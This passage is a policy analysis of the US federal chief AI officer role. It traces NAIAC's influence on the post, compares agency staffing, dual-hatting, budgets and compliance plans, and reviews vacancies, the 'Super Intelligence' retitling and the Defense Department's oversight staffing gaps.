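Giving the job to a CIO has practical advantages. M-24-10 told agencies to enforce its safeguards through existing procedures where possible, such as the security authorization that IT systems need before use. CIOs already have influence over those procedures, while a new CAIO would have to build it from nothing. But a CIO who has just bought an AI system may be reluctant to find fault with it.

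Suppose the department's benefits office wants an AI tool to flag fraudulent claims, a use that M-25-21 presumes to be high-impact. The official NAIAC proposed would first ask whether something simpler, such as more random audits, would work as well. Under M-24-10, only the CAIO could have exempted a listed use, but under M-25-21, a manager in the benefits office could decide that the tool is not high-impact because a caseworker reviews every flag, and send the CIO a note. That reason is insufficient, because under M-25-21 AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight. The test is whether the flag is a principal basis for the decision. A CAIO with time to read the note would catch the mistake, but this CIO, who is also the CAIO, may well not have time.

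### How much credit NAIAC deserves

In a May 2024 summary of its impact, NAIAC said that Executive Order 14110 "operationalized many of NAIAC's recommendations" and listed the designation of CAIOs first. The timing fits that claim, and so does much of the content: a senior official in each agency, the option of using a CIO, an agency strategy, and an OMB memorandum to define the post.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had proposed agency AI leads two years before NAIAC's advice, though only for national security agencies. At least the Defense Department and the Department of Health and Human Services already had chief AI officers when NAIAC's advice became public, according to Nextgov's *President’s AI advisory committee says the government needs clearer leadership* (2023). NAIAC acknowledged that such posts existed by asking for chief AI officers at agencies "where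 one does not yet exist".

The AI LEAD Act matches the executive order more closely than NAIAC's report does. Senator Gary Peters introduced it on July 13, 2023, with the Republican John Cornyn as a co-sponsor. The bill, U.S. Senate's *To establish the Chief Artificial Intelligence Officers Council* (2023), also names chief AI officers and AI Governance Boards in its full title. It would have required each agency's officer to write an AI strategy and given OMB three months to set up a council of the officers, as MeriTalk reported when a Senate committee approved it 10 to 2. The order contains all of these elements, whereas NAIAC mentioned governance bodies only in general terms. The bill came two months after NAIAC's report, so Peters may have drawn on NAIAC's work, but that would be hard to show from the texts alone.

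The proposals most particular to NAIAC are a better test of its influence. The executive order's section on agency AI management did not include the deputy secretaries' meetings through the President's Management Council or give the CAIO the power to decide whether a tool was appropriate in the first place. Others were also proposing most of what the administration adopted. NAIAC probably strengthened the case for CAIOs, especially for having them outside the national security agencies, but the government might well have created the post without it. Establishing more than that would require early drafts of the order or accounts from the officials who wrote it.

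## Checking whether agencies gained effective AI leadership

An agency can create a CAIO in an afternoon by adding a title to its CIO's email signature. NAIAC wanted more than that. Its criteria imply five tests, and for each of them some evidence is much better than the rest:

| Test | Good evidence | Weaker evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Named publicly | A name and contact on the agency's website | OMB's word that an officer exists |
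| Senior | Senior Executive Service rank and regular contact with the deputy head | A title containing "chief" |
| Expert | Experience of building, testing or governing AI | A long career in IT |
| Resourced | Money and staff assigned to the officer | A large AI budget spread across the agency |
| Able to stop a use of AI | Systems the officer has refused, changed or retired | A written procedure for doing so |

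The fullest check so far is the January 2025 white paper by Wang and colleagues. They searched public records up to October 20, 2024 for the CAIOs, compliance plans and budget requests of 266 federal agencies and subagencies, and interviewed at least six CAIOs anonymously. They found useful evidence on publicity, expertise and resources. They recorded the CAIOs' other titles but not their grades, and acknowledged they could not assess whether the posts were effective.

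Daniel Ho, the NAIAC member who co-wrote the 2022 study, also co-wrote this one, and had recommended such posts to a Senate committee in May 2023. His involvement matters little for the counts, which others can check against the published agency-by-agency data, but it matters more for the interpretation. The researchers blame the weaknesses they found on how agencies filled the post, without considering whether the post was a good idea.

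### Thirty, 76 or 94 percent

Wang and colleagues found a publicly named officer at 80 of the 266 agencies, or 30 percent. The share was 76 percent among parent agencies (those not part of a larger agency) and 94 percent among 35 large agencies. The large agencies with a named officer were all 24 CFO Act agencies and 9 of the 11 other independent agencies with at least 1,000 employees. The exceptions were the Federal Communications Commission and the U.S. Agency for Global Media.

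The figures differ so much because one counts only parent agencies, while the other also counts subagencies. If a department has an officer but none of its ten bureaus does, it scores one out of one in the first count and one out of eleven in the second.

NAIAC asked for officers at least at cabinet-level and CFO Act agencies, so the 94 percent figure is the closest measure of whether agencies did what it asked. The rate for CFO Act agencies alone was 100 percent. The 30 percent figure measures compliance with OMB's broader rule in M-24-10, which, according to Wang and colleagues, most people understood to cover subagencies too, though the text was ambiguous. If the rule covered only parent agencies, the compliance rate was 76 percent.

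All three percentages are minimums. M-24-10 required agencies to tell OMB, but not the public, who their officer was, so some of the other 186 agencies probably had one. In May 2024 an OMB spokesperson said that all 24 CFO Act agencies and dozens of smaller ones had named officers, according to Axios' *Federal agencies tap chief AI officers* (2024). The White House's public list covered only 69 agencies that October. An outside review, the National Fair Housing Alliance's *From Policy to Practice* (2024), had already listed a lack of transparency about the officers among its main findings. This lack of transparency is a failing by NAIAC's standard, because the committee's first step was to make clear who leads AI in each agency and whom to contact.

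### One official with two jobs

Of the 80 named officers, 71 (89 percent) were dual-hatted, meaning they held the title in addition to their main job. At least 23 were also CIOs, 12 were chief data officers and 5 were chief technology officers. Some held three titles, including the Federal Trade Commission's officer, who was also its CIO and chief data officer.

The officers whom Wang and colleagues interviewed gave practical reasons for this. M-24-10 gave agencies 60 days to fill the post and no money for a new executive. Someone already inside the agency knew its systems and data, and had working relationships that a newcomer would have to build. One interviewee said that organizations may resist adding another top-level post. Others said that small agencies might not have enough AI work for a full-time officer.

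Officers at larger agencies saw more benefit in a dedicated post. They had more AI projects to follow and had to answer questions from Congress, oversight bodies and the press, which left officers who also held another post little time to think about their agency's use of AI as a whole. Agencies had also known since the executive order and OMB's draft in late 2023 that the requirement was coming, which weakens the deadline as an excuse.

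Expertise is a separate problem, though dual-hatting probably made it worse by limiting the choice to people who already held senior jobs. Forty-five of the 80 officers had worked in technology outside government, but only a minority of those appeared to have worked mainly on AI. Three had doctorates in computer science. A degree is a crude measure, and a good manager can hire specialists, but one interviewee thought that even the council of chief AI officers knew too little about AI. Only the Justice Department went outside government, choosing Jonathan Mayer, a professor of computer science and public affairs. (The researchers looked only at each officer's previous job, and Mayer had worked in government earlier in his career.)

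Dual-hatting therefore seems reasonable at a small agency with a few low-risk tools, but hard to defend at a large department, where M-24-10 required AI to be a primary part of the officer's job. This conclusion rests on interviews with a handful of officers, who may not be typical. Wang and colleagues also did not compare how dual-hatted and dedicated officers performed, so they could not show that agencies with full-time officers governed AI better.

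### Money and staff

The researchers found fiscal year 2025 budget documents for 240 of the 266 agencies. Of those 240, 146 (61 percent) did not discuss AI. The other 94 did, and 60 of them gave AI its own budget line. Counting the 26 agencies whose documents were not found as having made no specific request for AI raises the share to 65 percent, which slightly overstates the gap.

Only 18 agencies and subagencies explicitly asked for money for a chief AI officer. Outside the Defense Department, requests to support the officers' offices averaged $270,000, perhaps enough for one or two experienced employees. Twenty agencies asked for staff to support the officer, and apart from Defense, they requested one to nine people each. The Transportation Department, for example, asked for just over $500,000 and four positions.

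The Defense Department asked for $435 million for its Chief Digital and AI Officer. This request is not a fair benchmark for other agencies because the office was set up in 2022, before the CAIO requirement, and it builds and runs AI and data programs as well as overseeing them.

These figures are weak evidence of how well agencies supported their officers. They show what agencies requested, not what Congress provided, and a CIO could assign existing staff to AI work without mentioning it in a budget request. Their timing also makes them less useful, since Transportation's proposal is dated March 8, 2024, almost three weeks before OMB issued the final M-24-10. Compliance plans from later that year are better evidence, and they show that agencies were still short of money. The Commerce Department described AI governance as "broadly unfunded", and 28 of the 42 agencies that published plans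 reported barriers to responsible AI use, most often a lack of resources, expertise or technical infrastructure.

### Why a compliance plan is not control

By October 2024, 30 of the 35 large agencies (86 percent) had published either a compliance plan or a statement that they did not use AI covered by M-24-10. This was a large improvement in paperwork over an earlier executive order, under which only 12 percent of agencies had published the required AI plans.

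Even a complete and accurate agency plan is little evidence that the chief AI officer controls how the agency uses AI. The plan may describe how the officer will shut down a system that breaks the rules, but the officer may not know about every system, program offices may not submit theirs for review, and the deputy secretary may side with the program office in a dispute.

Thirty-two of the 42 plans gave the goals of the agency's AI governance body, but only 14 described how the body would meet them. Fourteen agencies said they had safeguards for generative AI, and nine described how they put them in place. The researchers scored the plans against an OMB template they had reconstructed from wording repeated across the documents, so an agency could score well by answering every prompt. Based on several officers' accounts, Wang and colleagues warned of "compliance theater", in which agencies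 follow the formal rules without exercising real leadership.

The next round of plans, under M-25-21, had similar weaknesses. Most agencies published them in September and October 2025, along with AI strategies. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) compared four agencies' procedures for high-impact AI. The General Services Administration had the most developed process. A dedicated safety team reviewed possible high-impact uses, and requests to waive a safeguard went to both the CAIO and a senior board. The Department of Homeland Security tracked its waivers but did not disclose whether it had granted any. The Labor Department expected to grant no waivers, as did the Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, a small agency still writing its waiver procedure.

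An agency may expect no waivers because it is applying every safeguard or because it classifies very few systems as high-impact, and its plan doesn't show which. Langevin wrote shortly before the April 2026 deadline for agencies to make their high-impact systems compliant or stop using them, so she could compare procedures but not results.

Outside audits are better evidence because they show whether agencies fix known problems. In December 2023 GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies on meeting federal AI requirements, such as correcting incomplete and inaccurate AI inventories. By July 2025 agencies had carried out four of the 35, and 16 of the 19 agencies had carried out none. CAIOs had been in place at most of these agencies for more than a year by then.

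The officers' workload was also growing. Federal agencies reportedly more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). GAO urged agencies to collect and apply lessons from their AI purchases. The Department of Veterans Affairs, one of the larger users, told GAO that it had difficulty complying with federal AI policies, getting enough money and technical resources, and hiring people with AI skills.

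### Vacancies and new titles

M-25-21 gave agencies without an officer 60 days to name one. GovCIO's roster of October 19, 2026 suggests that some large agencies have since fallen behind. It covers 21 of the 24 CFO Act agencies, leaving out the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Small Business Administration and the Agency for International Development:

| Status of the post | Agencies |
| --- | --- |
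| Officer named (9) | Agriculture, Commerce, Defense, Education, Interior, Labor, Treasury, Environmental Protection Agency, General Services Administration |
| Acting officer (7) | Health and Human Services, State, Transportation, Veterans Affairs, NASA, National Science Foundation, Office of Personnel Management |
| Officer unknown (5) | Energy, Homeland Security, Housing and Urban Development, Justice, Social Security Administration |

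Two years earlier, every CFO Act agency had a publicly named officer. The comparison is rough, because GovCIO's reporters relied partly on LinkedIn profiles, and a post listed as "unknown" is not always vacant. Homeland Security and Housing both have new CIOs, who may also have become chief AI officers. It is also doubtful that some of the named officers still hold the post. For example, Interior's compliance plan names Jay McMaster, but his LinkedIn profile has shown a different job since February 2026. Still, the public could not easily find out who leads AI at five large agencies, including two that handle law enforcement and one that pays benefits to tens of millions of people.

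Turnover has been high but uneven. The officers at Agriculture and the General Services Administration have held their posts since 2023, while the State Department has had an acting officer since January 2025. Mayer, the one officer hired from outside government, left Justice in early 2025, and GovCIO lists no successor. An acting officer can have the full legal powers of the post but may find it harder to refuse a senior colleague's project when a permanent replacement could arrive soon. Dual-hatting also continues, with at least six of the nine named officers holding another title.

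On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an executive order directing agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in documents other than statutes. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explained that the order defines the new term by reference to the existing legal definition of AI. A State Department cable extended the change to official titles but kept the legal language, according to *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026).

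By October 2026, Treasury and the Federal Trade Commission each had a "chief SI officer", and Health and Human Services had an acting "chief super intelligence officer". These are new titles for the chief AI officer, and they aren't evidence that anyone gained new powers. Agencies still use both "AI" and "SI", so finding an agency's officer may require searching for both.

### The best-funded office

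The Defense Department's AI office had far more money than any other, so it is a useful test of whether funding solves the problem. In November 2024 the DoD Office of Inspector General found that the department had not clearly defined the Chief Digital and AI Officer's roles, because key policy documents were still in draft that June. The department has since given the officer a charter.

In August 2025 the deputy secretary of defense placed the department's chief digital and AI officer under the under secretary for research and engineering to speed up AI adoption, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). The officer had reported directly to the deputy secretary. The move may bring the office closer to the department's technical work, but it puts another official between the officer and the person who can settle disputes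 across the department. The office also abolished its chief technology officer's directorate, which had received more than $340 million in fiscal year 2024. An official told DefenseScoop that this had little effect on the office's mission because the other directorates had their own technical staff.

GAO reported in October 2026 that the office had collaboration and staffing problems in its work on "Responsible AI", the department's program for making AI safe and trustworthy. As of February 2026, the office had filled only three of ten authorized positions for that work, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The department had reported 378 uses of AI by then. The council that coordinates the program did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still had no charter, according to *Pentagon Responsible AI* (Bot Mutiny,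 2026), an account of the GAO report.

GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each. Four said that no requirements for that use matched the department's Responsible AI principles, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's output, as EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reported. Ten selected cases cannot represent all 378, but they show that an agency can have a full-time officer and hundreds of millions of dollars and still neglect oversight if the money goes mainly to building and deploying AI. NAIAC's resource test should therefore include the number of people the officer has to review systems, as well as the size of the budget. The department agreed to GAO's recommendations to define the council's role and address the staffing gap.

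In November 2026 the Department of War renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) the Super Intelligence Office and said that existing programs would continue without interruption, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

### A post without its own statute

GAO's July 2025 list of agencies' current AI duties included having a chief AI officer. That duty came from M-25-21, not from an act of Congress. GovCIO's October 2026 roster still traces the posts to Biden's order and Trump's memorandum.

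The main attempt to change this, the AI LEAD Act of 2023, passed neither chamber and lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. A Senate bill introduced later in 2025 is also called the AI LEAD Act, but it covers product liability for AI systems, not chief AI officers. Congress has often passed AI measures as part of its annual defense authorization acts, so anyone checking the post's legal status should search those acts as well as separate bills.

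A statute would make the post harder to abolish, but it would not fill the vacancies or give the officers staff unless Congress also set minimum resources and a deadline for replacing officers who leave. In the meantime, the AI in Government Act requires OMB to update its guidance to agencies by April 3, 2027, and every two years after that until 2037, and OMB could strengthen, weaken or drop the post in each update.
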